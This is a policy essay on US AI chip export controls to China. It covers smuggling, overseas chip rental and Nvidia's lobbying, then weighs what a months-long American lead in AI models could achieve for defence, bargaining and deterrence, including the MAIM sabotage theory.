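Chinese AI executives say they are short of chips. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a large Chinese cloud company as calling the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". Leading Chinese labs have also said that a shortage of compute, which they blame on the controls, is one of the main limits on their models. Companies that want more chips have a reason to say this, and Anthropic, which chose these examples, wants tighter controls. But the executives were contradicting their own government, since Chinese officials and state media tend to call the controls futile.

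Chinese companies' purchases are better evidence than their statements. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Nvidia makes these cards for gaming and design work, and they fall just under the limits in the export rules. A company with enough data-centre chips would have little reason to buy them.

China's own factories produce far too little to fill the gap. Anthropic cites an estimate, by an analyst it does not name, that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, measured in total processing performance. The estimate is based on the two companies' product plans, so it assumes that both make what they intend to. It leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors and the chips of Google and Amazon. The drop from 4% to 2% doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei will make less, since the same drop would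 occur if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed level.

Other estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, expected SMIC to make only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to install over 14 million AI processors. *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, in Tom's Hardware, noted that the figure assumed no growth in SMIC's capacity since the year before. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip supplies, once expected that Huawei would be able to make millions of chips in one year and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory would limit it the next.

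Some of Huawei's best chips also came from foreign factories. In a December 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's recent gains came from a chip obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected its next chip to be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories (The Straits Times, *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*).

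Memory is probably the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production now. Only about 16% of the AI chips Huawei made in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. For the rest, Huawei relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Manufacturing capacity is scarce too. By November 2025, the Chinese government was rationing production at the chipmaker SMIC to put Huawei's orders first, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

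### Licences and deliveries

In late 2025 President Trump began to allow some sales of advanced chips to China, but very few of the chips seem to have arrived. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records in November 2026. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that chip companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. The approved chips were mainly Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. More than 30% were for companies that the Pentagon lists as alleged Chinese military companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba.

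Nvidia had planned to deliver the first 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy by May, but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to the same article. Mathur found that several of the largest orders in the records still had the status "not shipped".

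Both governments contributed to the delay. The American licences came with strict conditions and limits on volume, and Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying the H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers. The 879,868 approvals therefore added little to China's computing power, though they are evidence of what the Trump administration was willing to sell and what some Chinese companies wanted.

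### Smuggled chips

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, including its co-founder. Reuters describes a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. But according to the account of the indictment in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, $2.5 billion of servers were sold to a company in Southeast Asia, and $510 million worth then went to China, where Alibaba obtained them. Prosecutors allege that the defendants fooled auditors by setting up substitute servers and moving identification labels onto them.

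In a separate case, prosecutors in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging the illegal export of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips, 74 of which reached China. The suspects allegedly used shell companies and declared Japan as the destination. The authorities discovered the scheme while investigating drug smuggling, which suggests that many similar shipments go unnoticed. Neither case has reached a verdict.

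Investigators have spent more than two years looking into whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, sent Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed did not need a licence to buy chips for its own data centres, so its purchases were not illegal in themselves. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. In late November 2026 the American government put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, which essentially blocks further shipments. The blacklisting does not prove that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintains that it did not.

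There is firmer evidence that at least some restricted chips are in use in China. Bloomberg found in Chinese loan documents that two companies had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. One company had pledged a GB300 rack, which contains 72 chips, as security for a loan, and a public warranty database confirmed the model from its serial number. The other described a server with GB200 chips, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports. No licence has ever covered these models. The filings document only a handful of machines, although local media say the site was designed for up to 800,000 servers.

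The largest estimate of smuggling comes from SemiAnalysis. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The firm has not published how many chips this is, which models it counted or how it converted them into power. Tom's Hardware calculated that 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million of the newer B200s at 1,000 watts. The number of chips would be lower if SemiAnalysis also counted the power for cooling and other equipment.

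SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions to the database behind the estimate, so outsiders cannot easily check it. A later article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), supports the estimate with customs records. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. This is partly because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records only the next country they go to. The records also include ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But few ordinary servers cost as much as those that arrived through Malaysia and Indonesia, which averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each and rose sharply in price in 2026, so many of the servers on those routes probably contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis puts the trade visible in customs records at at least about $11 billion in 2026.

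$11 billion would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips at eight per server. Those chips would use at most about 0.2 gigawatts, so the published customs data account for only about a seventh of the 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but it shares the details only with subscribers.

American officials had a far lower estimate in July 2025, that about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). The same Bloomberg investigation found that Chinese companies planned to put about 115,000 such chips in data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, but people who knew the black market doubted that smugglers could supply so many.

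| What the number counts | Chips | Power at 700 to 1,000 watts per chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted chips in China, by US officials' estimate of July 2025 | about 25,000 | about 0.02 GW |
| Restricted chips planned for sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai, 2025 | about 115,000 | about 0.1 GW |
| Chips implied by the customs data for 2026 | about 220,000 | about 0.2 GW |
| Chips licensed from December 2025 to May 2026, mostly undelivered | 879,868 | 0.6 to 0.9 GW |
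| Restricted chips in China, by SemiAnalysis's estimate of November 2026 | 1.5 to 2.1 million | 1.5 GW |

The estimate of 25,000 was probably too low even when officials made it, and smuggling seems to have grown since. The $510 million of equipment in the Super Micro case alone would amount to about 10,000 chips at the prices above. The true number today is probably at least in the hundreds of thousands, but the 1.5-gigawatt figure is one firm's unverified claim.

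Enforcement can reduce chip smuggling. When Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export the chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. The high-priced imports that SemiAnalysis found in 2026 suggest that the trade later recovered or that smugglers shifted to fewer, more powerful machines.

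The American government has not always enforced its chip controls strictly. Axios reported that Trump approved tougher action against suspected smuggling at least three times in 2026 and that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, repeatedly delayed it. Thomas notes in *SemiAnalysis Suspects US Intelligence Role in Jensen Huang's Exit* that the Commerce Department disputes Axios's account of a White House meeting on the subject.

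### Chips rented abroad

China has got more compute from renting chips than from smuggling them, according to 80,000 Hours. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway, but most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asia. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

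The November 2026 rule on remote access had quick effects. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to a report in the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz cited by Nanos and colleagues. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for new projects.

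These reports cover only the first weeks, and suppliers may have paused out of caution until they understood the rule. Chinese companies can still use data centres in the United States. But if the new limits last, they will restrict China's largest source, and Chinese labs should feel the effect in 2027.

### The argument for denying chips

Supporters of controls want to keep as many advanced chips from China as possible. Their argument has four premises:

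1. Compute largely determines how good a country's models are and how many copies it can run.
2. China cannot make enough advanced chips for itself for several years.
3. Smuggling, renting and other evasion replace only part of what the controls withhold.
4. The shortage does not speed up Chinese chipmaking so much that it cancels the benefit.

If all four hold, China gets better models later and can use them less widely.

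There is good evidence that chip controls have held China back, especially in how widely it can use AI. Every running copy of a model needs chips, while a lab can partly make up for a shortage of training chips by distilling American models. Chinese labs have also found ways to save compute, but Anthropic argues that these have not made up for the shortage.

The formula that fits the Institute for Progress's estimates adds about 3.25 months to the American lead for each doubling of the American advantage in compute. If Chinese labs lost the two-thirds of their compute that 80,000 Hours expects to come from American chips, that advantage would triple, adding about five months. This rough estimate is high for the near future because no new rule can remove the chips already in China. The formula also has little evidence behind it.

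The second premise seems sound for 2026 and 2027, given Huawei's small output and its lack of Chinese-made memory. The third is the weakest. If Chinese companies can smuggle more than a million chips and rent even more compute, the controls have mostly made American chips more expensive and harder to get. But Chinese labs would surely have bought many more if they could have ordered them openly, since chip companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China in six months.

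Supporters of denial defend the fourth premise by pointing out that Beijing wanted chip independence anyway. It launched its Made in China 2025 plan and national chip fund years before the 2022 controls. The controls may still have made that effort more urgent and given Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

The Chinese government already decides whose orders SMIC fills first, and it could reserve scarce chips for the army or its hackers in the same way. The controls are therefore more likely to slow the spread of AI through Chinese industry than to deprive the state of the smaller number of chips it needs for its highest priorities.

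### The argument for selling chips

Nvidia and some officials want to sell to China so that its developers continue to depend on American technology. Trump gave a version of this reason in December 2025, when he said that H200 sales would help American companies by cutting demand for Chinese chips. The government would also take a 25% fee. Put fully, the argument goes:

1. If Chinese developers cannot buy American chips, they will use Huawei's.
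2. Huawei needs those customers, because their money pays for better chips and their programmers improve its software.
3. If American companies sell to them instead, the developers will stay with Nvidia's software and Huawei will improve more slowly.
4. Keeping China dependent is worth more to the United States than the AI progress that the chips make possible.

*Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the technology consultancy Futurum, supports this view. It presents Huang's position as a warning that denying China chips works only for a limited time and speeds up the growth of the Chinese industry it is meant to prevent.

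SemiAnalysis prefers that Chinese labs rent chips outside China. In its view, American companies then earn the profit, and the US government can monitor the labs and cut off their access almost immediately. This is a stronger argument than Nvidia's for keeping China dependent on American chips, because Washington cannot switch off an H200 in Beijing. But once a lab has finished training a model, it can copy the weights and take them home, as the engineers in Malaysia planned to do, so the threat of a cut-off matters much less after that. SemiAnalysis also claims only that renting makes China "even slightly" less motivated to use its own chips.

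### What Beijing and Chinese buyers did

Chinese developers' behaviour has not quite matched either expectation behind the argument for selling American chips to China: that they would buy the chips freely when they could, and that they would turn to Huawei when they could not.

In September 2025, after Washington had allowed sales of chips designed for the Chinese market, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy one of them, Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα* attributes this to the Financial Times. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed and that the company could serve a market only if the country wanted it to. Beijing similarly discouraged purchases of the H200 a few months later. It was already protecting Huawei's market, so an American decision to sell could not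 by itself take that market from Huawei.

When sales were illegal, Chinese companies still used American chips by renting them, smuggling them and buying gaming cards. This is strong evidence against the first premise, since a ban did not end their dependence on Nvidia. It is equally a problem for supporters of denial, because the companies could still get the chips.

Huawei also could not make enough chips for its customers, even with the government giving it priority at SMIC, so Nvidia's sales would mostly have added to China's computing power rather than taking customers from Huawei. Mowshowitz makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, noting that everyone is short of compute and that China can make only limited numbers of chips, even much worse ones. The cloud executive whom Anthropic quotes also dismissed the idea that importing American chips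 would slow China's push for self-sufficiency. The executive wanted the imports, but the remark contradicts what Nvidia tells American officials.

In 2025 Moolenaar proposed a compromise that would let American companies sell chips just better than the best China can make in quantity, with the limit rising as China's chips improved. The companies could then compete with Huawei without giving China much that it lacked. The proposal depends on a reliable estimate of Chinese production, which the experts disagree about.

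Limiting each chip's performance also does little without limiting how many are sold. In 2025 Nvidia was lobbying to sell China the B30A, a chip with half the performance of its best model at half the price. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) judged that the B30A would give buyers roughly the same capabilities as the best model, since they could buy twice as many.

### Whether China can supply itself by 2028

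The case for selling chips to China would become stronger if Huawei could make more chips than Chinese customers wanted, because it would then have to compete for orders. Most forecasts put that well after 2028. Huawei's plans imply that its output will be an even smaller fraction of Nvidia's in 2027 than in 2026. China's own EUV machines are unlikely to make working chips until 2028–2030, and large-scale production would take longer. Even in Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, China's chip production is weak, and its labs keep up by smuggling chips, renting computing power and distilling other labs' models.

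Most of these forecasts come from people who want to keep the controls, and Huawei's output has surprised analysts before. Nvidia has its own interest in arguing the opposite. In November 2025 Huang told the Financial Times that China was "going to win the AI race", then said instead that it was "nanoseconds behind America". FDD (2026), a think tank that favours strict controls, countered in congressional testimony that China's inability to make advanced chips at scale was the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States. The published estimates favour FDD's view over Huang's for the next two years.

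Controls on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run than controls on chips, because they limit how many chips Huawei can make, whoever its customers are. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis opposes a law against renting chips to Chinese companies but supports the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten controls on the machines (Schneider, Patel and Nanos, *Jensen Out, MATCH Act In?*). Someone can therefore accept the argument for selling chips and also support the strictest limits on selling the equipment to make them.

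### Nvidia's interest in selling

Governments can use dominance like Nvidia's to protect their countries, but Nvidia has often opposed the restrictions on selling to China. Sales there bring it revenue and keep developers using its software. Nvidia also bears much of the cost of the restrictions, while the whole country shares the security benefits. When the US government stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and orders it could no longer use.

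A provision in the 2026 defence bill would have made chip companies offer their chips to American customers before selling them abroad. Members of both parties supported it, but Nvidia opposed it, and Congress dropped it from the final law (Roll Call, 2026). Nvidia also warned in August 2026 that the bill against renting chips to Chinese companies could materially affect its business. It has opposed a bill that would require chips to verify their location, although it has built optional software for customers that can do this.

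Losing sales to China might cost Nvidia less than the company suggests. American buyers want more chips than they can get, and Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand in 2026 or 2027. Nvidia would therefore find other buyers for most of the chips it cannot sell to China. Its stronger commercial reason to want to sell there is probably long-term, since Chinese programmers who learn to use Huawei's chips may never return to Nvidia's.

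For years Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling to China. He also suggested that Nvidia's largest systems were too big to smuggle, although smugglers can send a rack through a third country as ordinary freight. By July 2025 Kessler was treating smuggling as an established fact, according to The Decoder's *Bloomberg*. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it". Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that he blamed companies far down the supply chain. Nvidia may have lacked proof of particular diversions, and it cannot follow every chip after a sale, but a company that gains from sales has little reason to look hard for evidence that would end them.

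Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, four days after Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026) notes that neither Nvidia's press release nor its official filing gave a reason for his resignation. Huang has since testified that he had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed from late 2024 until early 2026. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed during that period. He said that he gave her no confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. In November the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was. Investigations are continuing, and it is not known whether the relationship affected any sales.

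On 17 November the board said it did not intend to reinstate Huang, but it reinstated him six days later (Beebom, *Jensen Huang Returns as NVIDIA CEO in Surprise U-Turn*, 2026). It had first consulted senior American officials, and Trump had publicly supported Huang's return. Huang denies that Trump pressured the board. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, created the post of chief compliance officer, and introduced software to help detect smuggled chips.

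At the Senate hearing, Huang said the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). The argument for a responsible leading company requires more restraint than that, because Nvidia can obey every rule while lobbying to loosen the rules.

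## What a lead can and cannot protect against

Export controls may keep Chinese models some months behind, but the delay protects people only if someone uses it. By most measurements from late 2026, the gap was half a year or slightly more. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, also estimated it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A leading country could use the time to overpower its rivals, fix its own weaknesses or bargain. It could also use its larger supply of chips to run more AI for defence.

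### Overpowering every rival

In a 2014 book, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises his conditions for gaining one. The leading project's AI must become far more capable than anyone else's. Whether it does depends mainly on the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. It also depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's ideas and whether a government seizes the project or breaks it up.

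If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, almost any lead is enough, because the leader finishes before the next project starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom also gives an example of a one-year takeoff, in which an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and three more to become superintelligent. A leader with a six-month start finishes while its rival is still three months short of that turning point. With these numbers, any lead of more than three months lets the leader finish before its rival reaches the turning point.

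Without a takeoff, a lead of months is far too short to hold back state programmes. In April 2026 the best American model was about 8 points ahead of the best Chinese one on Epoch's index. Nobody could have used that lead to disarm China, which has nuclear weapons.

AI that speeds up AI research could change this, depending on how soon the rival's research speeds up too. Suppose both countries improve by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, roughly the recent pace, and the United States is six months ahead, or 7 points. American research then becomes three times as fast. The position six months later depends on China's research:

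| When Chinese research also becomes three times as fast | American lead after six months | Time China then needs to reach that American level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| never | 21 points | 18 months |
| six months after American research | 21 points | 6 months |
| at the same time as American research | 7 points | 2 months |

Suppose a US company is six months ahead of China when its rate of progress triples. If China's progress speeds up by the same amount six months later, China will still be six months behind, but the gap in ability will have tripled. If both speed up at the same time, the lead shrinks to two months. China could keep pace in this way by using American models for its own research, which Anthropic says Chinese labs already do.

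Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a project could gain such an advantage even without a sudden jump in ability. He imagined a change like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At ten times the speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called one of his key arguments "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version.

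The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's summary, objected that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. When a reader replied that the team only had to outdo the world's armies, Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than those armies. His objection has weakened as AI projects have grown, since by the same reasoning a project with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain. But Grace adds that a very capable AI gives nobody a decisive advantage if its copies work for many owners, as they do when a company sells access to its model.

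The idea has influenced American policy despite these doubts. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea became popular among policymakers, along with the beliefs that human-level AI was close and would arrive suddenly. Together these beliefs led Washington to focus on slowing China by restricting chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead matters, because he expects superintelligence to give a military advantage that perhaps only nuclear weapons have matched.

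A six-month lead could be decisive only if AI research accelerated sharply, the rival could not share in the acceleration, and the leader could overcome the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival caught up. The lead would not be decisive if the rival stole the model or if the takeoff depended on building new factories.

### A head start for defenders

Repairing software is a much more modest aim, and Anthropic has tried it. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

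The best public evidence of a benefit comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. It fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). AI found 271 of them, including 180 serious enough that an attacker could exploit them just by getting a user to visit a malicious page.

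In February, Mozilla's team used Claude Opus 4.6, an older public model, to scan nearly 6,000 files of Firefox code and confirmed 22 security flaws, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*. Mythos Preview found about twelve times as many, though Mozilla may also have searched more widely or become better at using the models. Security Boulevard's figures imply about 85 fixes in March, already four times the 2025 average, so the improvement probably did not come from Mythos Preview alone.

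Mozilla's experience is good evidence because the company had to check and repair the flaws itself. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that a few months earlier most AI-written bug reports were plausible but wrong, and wasted developers' time. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, now thinks "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). This is plausible if a program has a limited number of flaws and developers don't add new ones faster than they remove the old.

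The head start must be long enough for defenders to find a flaw, write a fix and install it. Mozilla released the 271 fixes on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and most copies of Firefox update themselves, so a few months are enough for a browser. Hospitals and power companies may need years, because they often run equipment that they can't easily switch off or update. Publishing a fix can also put them in more danger, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, then attack machines that nobody has updated.

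Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the limited release but expected similar abilities to spread before long. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag would put a comparable open-weight model between August and November 2026. In July, Kimi K3 was still well short of the best American models at attacking Chrome. Barry's later estimate would place GLM-5.3 at about the level American models had reached in the spring, when Mythos Preview appeared. But that estimate is based on a general trend, so it does not show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview.

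Other American companies have often been only weeks behind the leader. If one of them sells an equally capable model to the public, state hackers can try to use it through false accounts, as the group Anthropic called GTG-1002 did with Claude. Defenders can therefore lose their head start long before China builds such a model. How long the head start lasts depends on whether every company that reaches this level of ability restricts its model, or at least prevents customers from using it for attacks. If a company is a year ahead but sells its model to everyone on the first day, defenders get no head start.

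### More AI on defence

Parrack argues that the nine-to-one American advantage in compute is enough to run several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker, because more chips can run more copies of a model. The defenders' models need only be good enough to find the flaws that the attackers' models can find, so they don't have to be months ahead.

Having more AIs helps less when the defenders have many places to guard. Suppose the United States runs nine AI defenders for every Chinese attacker and spreads them evenly over ten equally important networks. If all the attackers go after one network, they slightly outnumber the defenders there. But defenders can reuse their work. Once an AI finds a flaw in Windows and Microsoft repairs it, the repair protects every computer that installs it.

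Most American chips also belong to companies that use them to serve customers, so a small water utility benefits only if it buys the service or someone provides it free. An attacker that needs only a few copies of a model can run them on smuggled chips. More chips therefore help defenders most with large, repetitive work, such as checking widely used code and watching for break-ins, but help less against a single well-prepared attack on a neglected system.

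### Bargaining with a lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would try to gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly and restricting rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries if they supported its efforts to promote democracy. Eventually its strongest opponents would be isolated and better off accepting the same bargain than competing.

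Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The strategy combines this reward with a military threat, which depends on turning better AI into better weapons, and that also takes factories and trained soldiers. For the reward to work, the coalition must have something that others cannot get elsewhere, but cheap Chinese open-weight models already give poorer countries an alternative for many ordinary uses.

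A lead probably has to last years to be useful in bargaining. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took two and a half years to produce agreements, from November 1969 to May 1972. China could wait out a shorter lead if it expected to catch up, but it would have more reason to make concessions if it expected the gap to keep growing. Forecasts of the lead therefore matter more in negotiations than its present length.

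Chips may be a better bargaining tool than models, because China's best foundry is about five years behind TSMC, while its best models are about half a year behind America's. But any chips Washington gives up in a deal would help China catch up, so it can't offer them freely.

Anthropic expects a large lead to help talks on AI safety, but the economist Jason Furman puts more weight on common interests. After visiting China in May 2026, he said in the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026) that people there were sincerely worried about AI safety and jobs. Two countries can agree to prevent accidents that would hurt them both, even if neither is ahead. A lead matters more for obtaining concessions that China would otherwise refuse, such as giving up military uses of AI.

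### Uses for which an older model is enough

Furman compares frontier models to ever faster cars. Racing drivers care about the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour, but most people don't. He thinks having the best model matters for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second best "just may not work". Having the best model also affects which companies become most valuable. The wider economy depends more on how people use AI in their jobs, so it may matter little which country reached the frontier first.

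He thinks the argument that America can't slow down because of China is partly sincere and partly a convenient excuse. He also thinks it is nearly impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading, although a country might protect "a small edge".

His distinction also applies to threats. In some contests, such as when a hacker and a defender search the same program for flaws, the result depends on having better AI than the opponent. For other uses, a model only has to be good enough, and a six-month lead delays the rival's use by six months at most. Once the rival's model is good enough, extending the lead doesn't take that ability away.

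Surveillance is the clearest example of the limits of a lead. Anthropic describes how Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications in Xinjiang. They didn't need a frontier model for this. Anthropic argues that better AI will make repression cheaper and more thorough, and could replace the people who now carry it out. A lead might delay these changes, but it would not undo the surveillance that already exists.

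*Fraud* is similar. A criminal needs a message or a fake voice that fools the victim, and a better American model doesn't make an older model's output less convincing. Banks might use better models to detect fraud, but many victims have no such protection. North Korea has no frontier developer, but it also uses AI to deceive employers and steal money.

The evidence on drones is mixed. A small aircraft can't carry the racks of chips that a frontier model runs on, so it has to use a smaller model or keep a radio link to a data centre. Thousands of cheap drones with adequate software might defeat a few excellent ones. But if both sides have enough drones, better software could determine which ones reach their targets. Anthropic expects a government to field a new ability of this kind within weeks of a model acquiring it. That seems realistic for an update to existing drones, but not for a new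 weapon that still has to be built.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre agree that reaching the frontier first is not enough. They see separate contests to bring AI into national security organisations and the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries adopt.

### How a rival could respond

While the leader uses its advantage, a rival can steal the model, spend more on its own chips, or put slightly older AI into its army faster. China also has a chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare-earth metals, and it restricted exports of some of them in 2025.

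More drastic responses become more likely as the lead grows, such as the move against Taiwan in the warning Bauschard cites. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that a country might react in extreme ways if it believed it was losing, even if it was wrong. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could instead make relations between the powers more stable.

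In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a theory of these responses with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under this theory, if a state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with covert cyberattacks, for example to spoil a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading AI powers are already in this situation, because sabotage is relatively easy.

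Under the nuclear doctrine, a state retaliates after an attack. MAIM requires it to act before the rival has done any harm, which raises several objections:

- *It is hard to know when to act.* Other countries can see a missile launch, but one training run looks much like another from outside. American companies also keep strong models unreleased for months. A rival could attack a harmless project or notice a decisive one too late.
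- *Sabotage may not last.* A company can copy its weights to another site and resume work. Several American companies are close to the frontier, so stopping one might achieve little.
- *The threat may not be credible.* Bombing a data centre in Texas would be an act of war against a nuclear power. Chinese leaders might do it if they expected to lose everything otherwise, but American leaders might not believe them.
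- *Better defences could make a crisis more dangerous.* If AI makes American networks very hard to break into, China loses the mildest form of sabotage and has only the more violent ones left.

The theory's supporters can answer that sabotage needn't be certain to succeed. A leader might hold back if it expected to lose a year's work, and cyberattacks could cause such delays without killing anyone. Deterrence is therefore possible, but it is a weak basis for stability because both sides would have to judge correctly how close the other was to dominance.

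The theory also implies a limit to how useful a lead can be. If sabotage works, other states may tolerate a lead that helps Mozilla repair Firefox but not one that would let the United States disarm them. If sabotage fails, they may turn to theft, a faster race or war. Either way, a plan to overpower every rival gives those rivals the strongest reason to interfere.

### The American nuclear monopoly

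The United States once had a much clearer lead in a decisive weapon, the atomic bomb. It tested its first on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted 49 months, more than seven times as long as the present lead in AI models and about twice as long as the longest lead in Anthropic's favourable scenario.

American officials disagreed about how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, thought it might last as long as 20 years. The government's scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949, a few weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 most likely. Espionage partly explains the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence detailed information,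 and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design.

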